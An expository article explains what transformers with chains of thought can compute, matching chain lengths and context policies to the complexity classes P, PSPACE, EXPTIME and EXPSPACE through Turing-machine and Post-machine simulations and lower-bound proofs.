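# Can transformers that reason in written steps solve polynomial-space and exponential-space problems?

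## Chains of thought, Turing machines, and classes of time and space

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in a string of text and produces the next piece, called a token. Given a hard question, a model usually writes intermediate tokens and reads them before it answers. These tokens are its chain of thought. Computational complexity theory is the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. We can use it to ask which problems a transformer can solve, given limits on how many tokens it can write and how many it can read at once.

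The answer depends on what happens to old tokens. Different theorems apply to models that keep all of them, discard some, start fresh copies of themselves on subproblems, or write to files.

### One token at a time

A token is a word or a fragment of a word, from a fixed finite alphabet. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how a transformer processes a string of tokens. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position takes a weighted average of information from positions in the string, followed by a small feed-forward network that transforms each position's vector separately. In a decoder, the type of transformer that generates text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier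 positions. The final vector at the last position determines the next token. The model appends that token to the string and runs again on the longer string.

Write F for the function that takes a string to its next token. Starting from an input w, the run is then

w₀ = w, and wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ followed by F(wᵢ).

(Chatbots often pick the next token at random from a distribution. With a fixed random seed, or a rule of always taking the likeliest token, F is an ordinary function, and the definition assumes as much.)

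In this set-up, the number of layers does not grow with the input, so one pass through the network is a fixed number of rounds of parallel work. A calculation whose steps depend on one another may not fit. The next token also depends only on the string, because the network can recompute all its internal vectors for old positions from the tokens. If the model will need an intermediate result later, that result has to be in the string, at least implicitly. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* uses the example of addition, where the simplest method takes twice as many steps for two 20-digit numbers as for two 10-digit ones. A model that writes down each digit and each carry only has to work on one column per step, because the carry is already in the text when it reaches the next column.

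In this literature, "a transformer solves a problem" means that some setting of its weights gives the right answer on every input, of every length. This does not require that training would ever find that setting, as Quanta Magazine also points out. The theory also assumes that the context can grow with the input, whereas a real model has a fixed maximum (Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example).

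### Turing machines and their configurations

To compare transformers with other computers, theorists use the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet Γ, a head that sits over one cell, and a finite set Q of internal states. Given the current state and the symbol under the head, a table of rules determines which symbol to write, whether to move the head one cell left or right, and which state to enter next. Some states end the run with a yes or a no. The machine's time is the number of steps it takes, and its space is the number of cells it uses. Machines with several tapes can be faster, but simulating them on one tape at most squares the time, which doesn't change the classes below.

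A configuration is a full snapshot of the machine: its state, its tape contents and the position of its head. Everything the machine will do from then on follows from it. (The string wᵢ has the same role in a transformer's run.) A machine that uses s cells has at most

|Q| · s · |Γ|ˢ

configurations: a choice of state, a choice of head position, and a choice of symbol for each cell. With 10 states, 2 symbols and 20 cells that comes to about 210 million. With 40 cells it is about 440 trillion.

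If such a machine runs for more steps than it has configurations, it must repeat a configuration. Because the machine is deterministic, it then repeats the same sequence of steps forever. A machine with s cells therefore either halts within as many steps as it has configurations or never halts. Since |Q| and |Γ| are fixed, the number of configurations is 2^(O(s)), where O(s) grows at most in proportion to s. Some machines do run for exponentially many steps before halting. For example, a machine that counts in binary from zero to the largest number that fits in s cells takes at least 2ˢ steps and needs at most a few extra cells.

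Time bounds space much more tightly than space bounds time. The head moves one cell per step, so in t steps it reaches at most t + 1 cells, though a long computation may need far fewer.

### Five classes

A "problem" here is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, and n is the length of the question being asked. A polynomial bound has the form nᵏ for some fixed k, and an exponential bound has the form 2^(nᵏ). P is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE is the class it can solve in polynomial space. EXPTIME and EXPSPACE are the corresponding classes for exponential time and exponential space.

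NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time machine can check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. A proposed list is easy to check, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group of 300. A nondeterministic machine can solve such problems in polynomial time. Its table may offer several moves at a single step, and it accepts if any sequence of choices leads to a yes.

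The classes nest:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME ⊆ EXPSPACE.

The first inclusion holds because a machine that can solve a problem doesn't need a proof of the answer. The second holds because a machine with polynomial space can try every possible short proof, erasing each one before writing the next. The third follows from the earlier counting argument, since a machine that decides a problem in space nᵏ takes at most 2^(O(nᵏ)) steps. The last holds because a machine can reach at most t + 1 cells in t steps.

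Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that the chain does not collapse entirely. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that a large enough increase in time lets machines solve more problems, and the proof works by building a contrary machine D. Given the description x of some machine M, D simulates M on the input x for up to 2ⁿ steps and then gives the opposite answer. D runs in exponential time. Suppose M solved the same problem as D in polynomial time. Padding M's description with useless rules makes n as large as one likes, so at some point M finishes within the 2ⁿ steps, and then D and M disagree about x. No such M exists, and P ≠ EXPTIME. The same trick with a budget of 2ⁿ cells gives PSPACE ≠ EXPSPACE. (There D also has to count steps, so that it can stop once M has run for longer than the number of its configurations.)

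### What is still open

So at least one of the three inclusions between P and EXPTIME is strict, and so is at least one of the two between PSPACE and EXPSPACE. Textbooks say nobody knows which, but that may be out of date at the end of 2026 and needs checking, because AI systems have solved many old problems since.

The biggest batch came in October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that resolve 372 open problems. None of them brings P versus NP closer to an answer, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). His index of the theory papers, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists no title that separates P from PSPACE either. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, with n now the number of variables. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies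 a list of clauses with three variables each, and it is the standard example of a hardest problem in NP. The new algorithms take time 2^(O(n/√log n)) when the number of clauses is proportional to n. For a million variables, √log n is only about 4.5, so the exponent is smaller but the running time is still far from polynomial. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the speed-up does not carry over to every NP problem, since translating a problem into 3-SAT can increase the number of variables. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) does give a similar saving for nondeterministic Turing machines in general. It shows that t nondeterministic steps can be simulated in at most 2^(O(t/√log t)) deterministic steps, which is also far from polynomial in t.

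In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications certain polynomials require. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, where a proof must account for every possible algorithm, not only arithmetic. On December 3, Computational Complexity still described P versus NP as open, and as now the biggest open problem in mathematics.

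No one has proved that P equals PSPACE; NP lies between the two, so such a proof would also have settled P versus NP. A proof that they differ is far off too. Ryan Williams showed in 2025 that anything a deterministic machine does in time t can be done in space O(√(t log t)), and *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (Ben Daniel, November 2026) still uses that bound as the benchmark. If the space could be reduced to tᵋ for every ε > 0, an algorithm with running time nᵏ would fit in space n (with ε = 1/k), so all of P would fit in linear space. Linear space is provably weaker than quadratic space, so P ≠ PSPACE would follow. With the exponent at one half, the same reasoning shows only that some problems in linear space need nearly quadratic time.

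Whether EXPTIME equals EXPSPACE is also open, and a padding argument connects this question to P versus PSPACE. Suppose P = PSPACE, and consider a problem that needs space 2^(nᵏ). If we add 2^(nᵏ) blank symbols to each input, the space needed is linear in the new input length. The padded problem is therefore in PSPACE, hence in P, and the original problem can be solved in time exponential in n. So P = PSPACE implies EXPTIME = EXPSPACE, and a proof that EXPTIME ≠ EXPSPACE would also show that P ≠ PSPACE. Proving EXPTIME = EXPSPACE would also be a breakthrough, because PSPACE ≠ EXPSPACE and it would therefore follow that PSPACE ≠ EXPTIME.

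### Complete problems

Because of these gaps, researchers usually describe how hard a problem is by showing that it is complete for a class. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, which makes it as hard as any problem in the class.

The standard example of a PSPACE problem is QBF, which asks whether a Boolean formula with "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers is true. For example, (x or y) and (not x or not y) holds when exactly one of the two variables is true. With "for all x there exists y" in front, the formula is true, since y can be the opposite of x, but with "there exists y such that for all x" it is false. A machine can decide QBF in polynomial space by trying both values of each variable in turn and remembering only its current place in the search. A model that can call itself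 evaluates the formula in much the same way.

Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved in 1973 that QBF is complete for PSPACE. To see why, let Rₖ(a, b) be the statement that a machine gets from configuration a to configuration b within 2ᵏ steps. This holds exactly when there is a midpoint c such that Rₖ₋₁ holds for both pairs, (a, c) and (c, b). A "for all" quantifier can express "for both pairs", so the formula has to spell out Rₖ₋₁ only once. Doubling the time therefore adds one short piece to the formula instead of doubling its length. By the counting bound, a machine with s cells halts within 2^(O(s)) steps, so about s doublings are enough, and a formula of polynomial length describes the whole run.

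J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that deciding whether the player to move can force a win in Go is EXPTIME-complete, for boards of any size under the basic ko rule. This rule forbids an immediate recapture that restores the previous position. A board with N points has at most 3ᴺ arrangements of stones, so a program can list every position, mark those already won, and work backwards until nothing changes, all in exponential time. This method works because the basic ko rule depends only on the last move. Under a "superko" rule, which forbids repeating any earlier position, the board alone no longer determines who wins, so listing the positions is not enough.

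The EXPSPACE example is the problem of deciding whether two regular expressions with squaring describe the same set of strings. A regular expression describes a set of strings using choice, concatenation and repetition. Squaring turns r into r followed by r. Ten squarings in a row produce 1,024 copies, so a short expression can describe very long strings. Meyer and Stockmeyer showed in 1972 that this problem is complete for EXPSPACE. They proved this by constructing an expression for every string that is not a correct record of an accepting run by a machine with exponentially many cells. Squaring makes this possible because comparing a cell with the same cell one step later requires skipping an exact, exponentially large number of symbols. If the expression is equivalent to one that describes all strings, the machine has no accepting run.

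An EXPTIME-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, because P ≠ EXPTIME is a theorem. A similar theorem shows that no machine with polynomial space can solve the squaring problem. Nearly everyone expects that QBF has no polynomial-time algorithm either, but this has not been proved.

### Alternation

QBF and Go both alternate between "there exists" (some value, some move of mine) and "for all" (every value, every reply of yours). Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer turned this alternation into a machine model in 1981. An alternating Turing machine branches as a nondeterministic one does, but each of its states is either existential or universal. It accepts from an existential state if at least one branch accepts, and from a universal state if all of them do. Its time is the length of the longest branch, and its space is the most cells that any single branch uses. Neither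 measure includes the number of branches, which can be enormous.

Their theorem lines the new classes up with the old ones:

- alternating polynomial time is PSPACE;
- alternating polynomial space is EXPTIME;
- alternating exponential time is EXPSPACE.

Alternating time thus corresponds to deterministic space, and alternating space to exponentially more deterministic time. QBF and Go illustrate the first two lines. A QBF game ends after polynomially many moves, one for each variable. In Go, the board stays small but play can last for exponentially many moves, which raises the problem from PSPACE to EXPTIME.

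### What a generating model spends

A Turing machine has two meters, time and space. For a language model it pays to keep four quantities apart.

Total tokens are all the tokens generated during a run, including those later discarded, and they correspond to time. Active context is what the model can read when it produces the next token, and its maximum length is the memory limit in most of the theorems. If the model keeps everything, each new token adds equally to both. If it can discard tokens, the total can keep growing while the active context stays short, much as with the binary counter. If its active context never exceeds s tokens, a deterministic model with no other memory has at most 2^(O(s)) different contexts, so by the earlier argument it either stops within that many rounds or repeats itself forever.

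Recursion adds another kind of memory. In a recursive call, the model starts a fresh context on a subproblem, and only the answer returns to the calling context. Recursion depth is the largest number of contexts open at once, with one active and the others suspended. At depth d, with at most s tokens per context, the system stores up to d·s tokens at a time. The model can read only the active context, at most s tokens, and a suspended context resumes only when its call returns. The total number of tokens processed over the whole run can be far larger than d·s. If every context above the bottom level makes two calls, a depth of 30 produces more than a billion contexts.

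An external store, such as a set of files, is memory outside the context that the model can read and overwrite by address. The model can access any part of the store at any time, whereas it can return to suspended contexts only in last-in, first-out order. The store can also be far larger than the context, since a 50-bit address picks out one cell among about a quadrillion.

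## Proofs for a chain of thought that keeps every token

The simplest way to generate text is to keep every token, so that the active context is the input plus the whole chain so far. Theorists understand this case best. A long computation needs a long context here, even if a Turing machine could do it on a short tape.

### Answering at once

A transformer without a chain of thought has only one pass in which to find the answer. Complexity theory has a class for shallow parallel computation of this kind, called TC0. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A problem is in TC0 if there are circuits for it, one for each input length n, whose depth is the same for every n and whose size is at most polynomial in n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if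 more than half of its inputs are 1, and a gate can have any number of inputs. (A simple program also has to be able to generate the circuit for any given n. Otherwise one could hide the answers to an undecidable problem in the choice of circuits.)

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with logarithmic precision can only solve problems in TC0. Logarithmic precision means that the numbers inside the model have O(log n) bits for an input of n tokens, about enough to store a position in the text. The proof replaces each part of the network with a circuit. Computing attention requires multiplication, division and sums of up to n numbers, and constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do all three. Since the network has a fixed number of layers, the combined circuit also has constant depth.

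Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that this limit still holds with more exact arithmetic, using polynomially many bits per number. It also holds for exactly computed averaging hard attention, an idealized version of attention in which each position takes a plain average over only the highest-scoring positions.

TC0 includes multiplying long numbers and finding the median of a list. It probably does not include evaluating arbitrarily long and deeply nested formulas of the kind (0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1). Proving this would also show that TC0 is not all of P, a question Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open in August 2026.

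QBF is provably outside TC0. Every problem in TC0 can be solved in logarithmic space, and translating a PSPACE problem into QBF also takes only logarithmic space. So if QBF were in TC0, all of PSPACE would fit in logarithmic space, which is impossible because the argument that separates PSPACE from EXPSPACE also separates logarithmic from polynomial space. Any transformer that answers at once therefore gets some quantified formulas wrong, though they may be long ones, since the proof does not establish errors at any particular small n.

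It also says nothing about a model that reads its own output, a case that Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly left out.

### One token for each step of the machine

They took it up the next year. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer can decide with t(n) intermediate tokens on inputs of length n. Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine with several tapes can decide in O(t) steps, and SPACE(s) those it can decide with O(s) cells, not counting a read-only tape that holds the input. Then

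TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n),

and, up to logarithmic factors,

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

The proof of the first inclusion uses a transformer that imitates a given Turing machine and writes one token per step. Each token records only what changed in that step: the state the machine entered, the symbol it wrote, and the direction the head moved. It leaves out the machine's full configuration, which could be very long. There are finitely many combinations of state, symbol, and direction, so they can serve as the alphabet.

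To write the next token, the transformer needs the current state and the symbol under the head. The state is in the last token. Finding the symbol takes three operations:

1. Add up all the moves so far, which gives the position of the head.
2. Find the latest earlier step at which the head was on that cell.
3. Read what the machine wrote at that step.

Suppose the head starts on cell 0 and in five steps writes a, b, c, d, e while moving right, right, left, left, right. The moves add up to +1, so the head is now on cell 1. The machine wrote on that cell in steps 2 and 4, so the cell contains the later symbol, d. A cell the head has not visited before still has its original content, which is an input symbol or a blank. Once the transformer has the state and the symbol, the machine's rule table determines the next token. The table is finite, so a small feed-forward network can store it.

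### The layer-norm hash

The second operation is the difficult one, because attention computes averages instead of sums. Averaging the head's moves at token i gives h/i, where h is the head position. Cell 7 is therefore represented as 7/50 at token 50 and as 7/80 at token 80, and the model has to match these two values to the same cell.

Another attention head can supply 1/i, by averaging a value that is 1 at the start-of-text token and 0 everywhere else. The pair (h/i, 1/i) points in the same direction as (h, 1), whatever i is. Only its length is different, and transformers already have a component that discards length. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a vector and rescales the result to a fixed length. The construction applies it to four numbers:

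φ(x, y) = layer-norm(x, y, −x, −y).

The negated copies make the mean zero, so only the rescaling matters, and i cancels:

φ(h/i, 1/i) = (h, 1, −h, −1) / √(2h² + 2).

This is the layer-norm hash of h. Attention scores an earlier token by taking the dot product of two vectors, one from the current token and one from the earlier token. If those vectors are the hashes of cells q and k, the score is

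(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

Multiplying out shows that (q² + 1)(k² + 1) − (qk + 1)² = (q − k)². The score is therefore 1 if the cells are the same and less than 1 otherwise. A miss by one cell near position h lowers the score by only about 1/(2h⁴), so cells 99 and 100 score about 0.999999995. Hard attention still picks the right cell if the arithmetic is precise enough to distinguish the scores, and a number of bits proportional to log h is enough.

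The head may have visited the cell many times, and hard attention would average over all those visits. To select the latest one, the construction subtracts a small penalty from each token's score. The penalty for token j shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/j⁴, so later visits score slightly higher. It is a combination of 1/j, 1/(j−1), 1/(j−2) and 1/(j−3), all of which attention heads can compute. The penalty is too small to give a wrong cell the highest score, because after at most j moves the head is within j cells of its starting point, and at that distance a mismatch lowers the score by more than the penalty does. The proof assumes that attention is restricted to strictly earlier positions, so that a token cannot match itself. It also assumes averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision and the option of normalizing only part of a vector.

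### Simulating the transformer

The upper bounds use the reverse simulation, in which a Turing machine imitates the transformer. For the time bound, the machine makes n + t passes, one for each token, and each pass compares the new token with at most n + t others. Each comparison takes time polynomial in log(n + t) because it involves only a few operations on short numbers. The total is about (n + t)² operations, which is t² + n² up to a constant factor.

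For the space bound, the machine stores only the tokens of the chain, not the transformer's internal vectors, which takes O(t) cells. To get each new token, it recomputes the entire pass from the text. It can do this in O(log(n + t)) cells because a single pass is in TC0, and it reuses those cells for the next token. This is extremely slow, but the bound doesn't limit time.

In 2023, lowering the space bound below t/log t would have required a major advance in complexity theory, as Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out, because CoT(t) includes everything a machine can do in t steps, and t/log t was the best known space bound for such machines. Ryan Williams's 2025 theorem was such an advance, and it lowered the bound for those machines to √(t log t). But the theorem doesn't by itself give a better bound for transformers. Applying it to the quadratic time bound gives about t cells again, because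 the square root cancels the square.

### From logarithmic to exponential chains

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can decide | Can it decide QBF? |
|---|---|---|
| none, or O(log n) | only problems in TC0 | no |
| O(n) | everything in linear time, and nothing that needs much more than quadratic time | only if P = PSPACE |
| polynomial in n | exactly P | if and only if P = PSPACE |
| exponential in n | exactly EXPTIME | yes |

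A chain of logarithmic length adds almost no power to a transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with such a chain stays within logarithmic space, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give the tighter bound of TC0. This bound holds because, with a fixed alphabet, there are only polynomially many chains of length O(log n), so a constant-depth circuit can contain a copy of each one. The circuit checks in parallel whether every token is what the transformer would have written at that point, and it outputs the answer from the one chain that passes.

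Linear chains are long enough to run any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once from left to right. The transformer writes down the state after each symbol. Simulating some automata is as hard as formula evaluation. One such automaton tracks the order of five objects through a long list of rearrangements, which is a case of the word problem of a finite group. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on such word problems were right every time with a chain, at every input length, and fell to chance when the chain was erased. It also proves that a shallow computation cannot produce a useful chain for such a problem, even approximately, so the tokens have to build on one another over a number of steps that grows with the input.

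For chains of polynomial length, the upper and lower bounds match. A transformer can simulate nᵏ steps of a machine with a chain of about nᵏ tokens, and a Turing machine can simulate that chain in about n²ᵏ steps. Squaring a polynomial gives another polynomial, so transformers with polynomial chains decide exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal believed this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class.

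So if P ≠ PSPACE, a transformer that keeps every token needs a superpolynomial chain for QBF. For Go under the basic ko rule, it needs one unconditionally, since P ≠ EXPTIME is a theorem. More generally, a problem that takes a Turing machine time T, with T well above n², requires a chain of roughly √T tokens. Thus, for every exponent a, some problems in P need chains longer than nᵃ. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, but add that it rarely helps with a specific problem in P, because very few strong lower bounds on running time are known for such problems.

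The space bound does give an unconditional lower bound for QBF, though a much weaker one. In the completeness proof, the formula for a machine with s cells has about s doublings, each adding about s symbols, so its length is about s², up to a logarithmic factor. Suppose a transformer could decide every quantified formula of length N with only N^0.4 tokens. Then one could replace any machine that uses n cells with one that uses about n^0.8, which the diagonal argument for space rules out. A chain for QBF therefore needs at least about √N tokens in the worst case, and presumably far more.

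Merrill and Sabharwal state their simulation only for machines that run in polynomial time. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) state that, for any context length S of at least n, the model can simulate any Turing machine that runs in O(S) steps, and a Turing machine can simulate the model in about S² steps. If S is 2^(nᵏ), squaring it only doubles the exponent, so chains of exponential length decide exactly the problems in EXPTIME. At this length, the model's numbers have about nᵏ bits, because their precision is logarithmic in S.

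PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME, so an exponential chain is enough for QBF. The context must hold the whole chain, however, because the model cannot erase the combinations of values it has already tried. A formula with 18 variables has 262,144 combinations, which at one token each would overflow a context of 256,000 tokens. For an EXPSPACE-complete problem, such as comparing regular expressions with squaring, an exponential chain suffices only if EXPTIME = EXPSPACE. A doubly exponential chain is always enough, because a machine with exponential space can run for at most doubly exponential time before it halts or repeats a configuration.

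### Earlier and later constructions

In 2019, Jorge Pérez and colleagues gave the first proof that transformers can imitate any Turing machine. They used the original encoder–decoder design, in which one network reads the input and a second one writes the output. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof relies on numbers of unlimited precision, averaging hard attention and vectors that encode each token's position. Some such resource is necessary, because the paper also shows that if an encoder–decoder transformer with fixed precision and no position information never stops writing, its output eventually repeats a fixed cycle in which no token occurs twice.

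In 2023 Guhao Feng and colleagues showed that a chain of thought lets a transformer solve a modular arithmetic problem that it very likely cannot solve in one pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, kept the precision constant and let the vector width grow with the logarithm of the running time. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026), that construction needs about t·log t tokens for t machine steps. Its position vectors depend on the problem, so the number of parameters grows faster than the running time.

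These constructions either use hard attention or let the model grow with the length of the computation. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. The survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta includes a 2026 result by Hongjian Jiang and colleagues that transformers with softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine. In the comparison by Brösamle and Eckstein, this is the only known proof for a softmax transformer that stays the same size for all inputs, and its construction needs exponentially many tokens to simulate t steps. The equality with P therefore holds for averaging hard attention, but this construction is far too slow to extend it to softmax attention.

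Even with hard attention, writing one token per Turing machine step can make the chain very long. Textbook algorithms assume that a computer can jump to any memory address at once, while a Turing machine has to move its head there cell by cell. Sorting n items takes about n·log n steps on a computer with such random access, but translating the algorithm to a Turing machine can raise this to n²·log n. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, avoid this increase by recording memory updates as pairs of an address and a value. Each instruction of the algorithm then takes at most about (log n)² tokens when the running time is polynomial. With ordinary tokens, this requires either vectors whose width grows slowly with the input or an added recurrent layer. The shorter chains matter for practical algorithms, but they don't change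 which problems can be solved with chains of polynomial length.

### Lower bounds on chain length

The √T bound is useless for easy problems, but *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that these can need long chains too. It uses a more restrictive model in which each attention head copies information from exactly one position. In this model, deciding whether a string of N bits contains an even or odd number of 1s, a problem called parity, takes a chain whose length is at least proportional to N. Writing down the running parity after each bit is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

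A head that attends to only one position can still compute a function that depends on every bit, because the whole input can influence which position it attends to. For example, a single head can check whether a string consists entirely of 1s by attending to a 0 if there is one. So the claim above doesn't follow just from the fact that every bit matters and each head attends to only one position.

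The proof therefore fixes some of the input bits in advance so that the attention heads attend to them instead of the free bits. With a suitable choice, each internal vector computed from the input depends on at most a constant number of the free bits. Fixing a constant number of further bits per token then determines every token of the chain. If the chain is much shorter than the input, most of the bits are still free when the whole chain, including the answer, is determined. This is impossible for parity, because flipping any free bit changes the answer.

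The same method gives a linear lower bound on chain length for finding the median of N numbers and for computing the middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers. A chain of length about N·log N can compute the full product using the Fourier transform, whereas the school method takes about N². Deciding whether a directed graph with V vertices and E edges has a path from one given vertex to another requires a chain of length proportional to E·log V in the worst case, which breadth-first search achieves.

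Amiri and colleagues also consider a chain of only dots, which gives the model extra passes but no place to write intermediate results. To compute parity, the length of such a chain would have to grow faster than any polynomial. They trained small transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and found that dots helped much less than running parities. The models could skip some of the running parities, but became unreliable when the chain included fewer than about a third of them.

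These bounds depend heavily on the model of attention. Tomlinson and colleagues cut the text at an arbitrary point and assume that only a few bits of summary and a few individual tokens can cross the cut. Parity is easy under this assumption, because one bit summarizes everything before the cut. The majority problem (are there more 1s than 0s?) and graph reachability both require a chain whose length grows linearly with the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used a roughly linear number of tokens on both problems and did much worse when its token budget was too small.

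But a transformer with averaging attention and logarithmic precision can compute majority without a chain of thought. A single head averages the bits, and the network compares the result with one half. Parity is also in TC0, and some idealized transformers can solve it in one pass, although trained ones usually fail on long strings. The linear lower bounds therefore don't apply to the model used to prove the equality with P. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another model of attention would allow a transformer to solve their problems with sublinear chains that it could also learn in practice.

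## Proofs for a model that can discard old tokens

A model that can discard old tokens can keep writing after its context is full, so the total number of tokens it writes can be exponential in its context length.

Discarding tokens raises the limit from P to PSPACE, but only if the model generates exponentially many tokens. It can then run the full search for QBF within a polynomial-size context. With polynomially many tokens, it still solves only problems in P, whether or not it discards any. Discarding tokens saves memory but not time, so the search for a formula with 50 variables can still take about 2⁵⁰ tokens, or roughly a quadrillion.

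### A sliding window

The simplest policy is to let the model read only its last s tokens, so that each new token pushes the oldest one out of view. In June 2025, Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, worked out exactly what such a model can do. WINDOW(s) is their class of problems that a transformer can decide with a window of O(s(n)) tokens on inputs of length n. There is no limit on the total number of tokens, and the model has the same number of parameters, with the same number of bits in each, for every input. For every non-decreasing s(n) ≥ n,

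WINDOW(s) = SPACE(s).

(The window has to be at least n tokens long, or the model could not read the whole input at once.)

It is easy to see that a Turing machine with O(s) cells can imitate the transformer. The machine keeps a copy of the last s tokens. To find the next token, it runs the network on this copy. Because the precision and the number of layers are fixed, the vectors at each position fit in a constant number of cells, so the working takes O(s) more cells. The machine then erases its working, deletes the oldest token and adds the new one. It uses the same cells again for every token, however long the run is. (It also has to compute the window length s(n) in that much space, which it can do for ordinary bounds such as polynomials and exponentials.)

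### Post machines

For the converse, the transformer has to imitate a Turing machine while losing its oldest token at every step, so it has to copy any information it still needs before the token holding it is discarded. Li and Wang noticed that the Post machine, an old model of computation, works the same way. A Post machine is a finite automaton with a queue. At each step it removes the symbol at the front and appends one at the back. The removed symbol and the current state determine the new symbol and the new state.

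The Post machine imitates a Turing machine with s cells by storing the tape in its queue and cycling through it repeatedly. It copies most cells unchanged from the front of the queue to the back. When the cell under the head reaches the front, the Post machine applies the Turing machine's rule.

Moving left is awkward because the cell on the left has already gone to the back by the time the head's cell arrives. The simulation therefore keeps one cell in its state and appends it only after removing the next one. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) calls this a delayed append.

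Take a tape of four cells, b a B b, where the capital letter marks the cell under the head. The Turing machine is in state q and has two rules:

- in state q, reading b: write a, move left, enter state r;
- in state r, reading a: write b, move right, enter state q.

The Post machine starts with the first cell in hand and the other three in its queue.

| Step | Removed | Appended | Queue afterwards | In hand afterwards |
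|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | a B b | b |
| 1 | a | b | B b b | a |
| 2 | B | A | b b A | a |
| 3 | b | a | b A a | b |
| 4 | b | b | A a b | b |
| 5 | A | b | a b b | b |
| 6 | a | b | b b b | A |
| 7 | b | A | b b A | b |
| 8 | b | b | b A b | b |

In step 2 the head's cell arrives while its left neighbor is in hand. The rule for state q moves the head left, so the Post machine appends the neighbor as a capital A and takes the rewritten cell, now an a, in hand. Steps 3 and 4 only copy cells. The first cell is then in hand again, and the tape correctly reads b A a b. In step 5 the head's cell arrives again, this time in state r. The Post machine takes the rewritten cell in hand, and its new state records that it must mark the next cell, which it does in step 6. After step 8 the tape reads b b A b.

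### The queue as a context window

The transformer writes one token for each step of the Post machine. Each token is a pair of the symbol the machine appends and the state it enters, including the cell in hand. The window is then the queue, with the oldest token at the front. In the example, the window is three tokens long, and each row of the table after the first corresponds to one new token.

To write the next token, the model needs only the symbol in the oldest token and the state in the newest. One layer with one attention head is enough. The position encoding gives a score of 2 to the token s − 1 places back, 1 to the current token and 0 to all the others. Hard attention copies the symbol from the token with the highest score, and the feed-forward network looks up the transition in a finite table. At the start of a run, the window isn't full yet, so there is no token s − 1 places back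 and attention falls on the current token. The network detects this case and writes a blank, which pads the tape to its full length. After that, each token matches the corresponding step of the Post machine, by induction.

For longer inputs, only the distance in the position encoding has to change. This requires knowing the space bound before the run starts. In their second paper, Li and Wang ask how a model could adapt when the bound is unknown. According to Zhou and Lu's *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), Qian Li, Xinyu Mao and Shang-Hua Teng have since shown that sliding-window transformers can work without position encodings.

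The fixed scores also help with softmax attention. In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, the difference in score between the right cell and its neighbor shrinks as the tape gets longer, and softmax has trouble separating nearly equal scores. With fixed scores, the difference is the same for every window length. Zhou and Lu set it to 256 in a queue simulation of the same kind. Because 32-bit arithmetic rounds e⁻²⁵⁶ to zero, softmax puts all its weight on one token, as hard attention does. The argument relies on that rounding, since exact softmax would leave a little weight on every other token. It also relies on software that subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials and does not add a small positive constant afterwards.

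### Polynomial and exponential windows

The equality holds for every reasonable s. Taking s = nᵏ for each k shows that polynomial windows give exactly PSPACE, and taking s = 2^(nᵏ) for each k shows that exponential windows give exactly EXPSPACE.

| Context length | Keeps every token | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| polynomial | P | PSPACE |
| exponential | EXPTIME | EXPSPACE |

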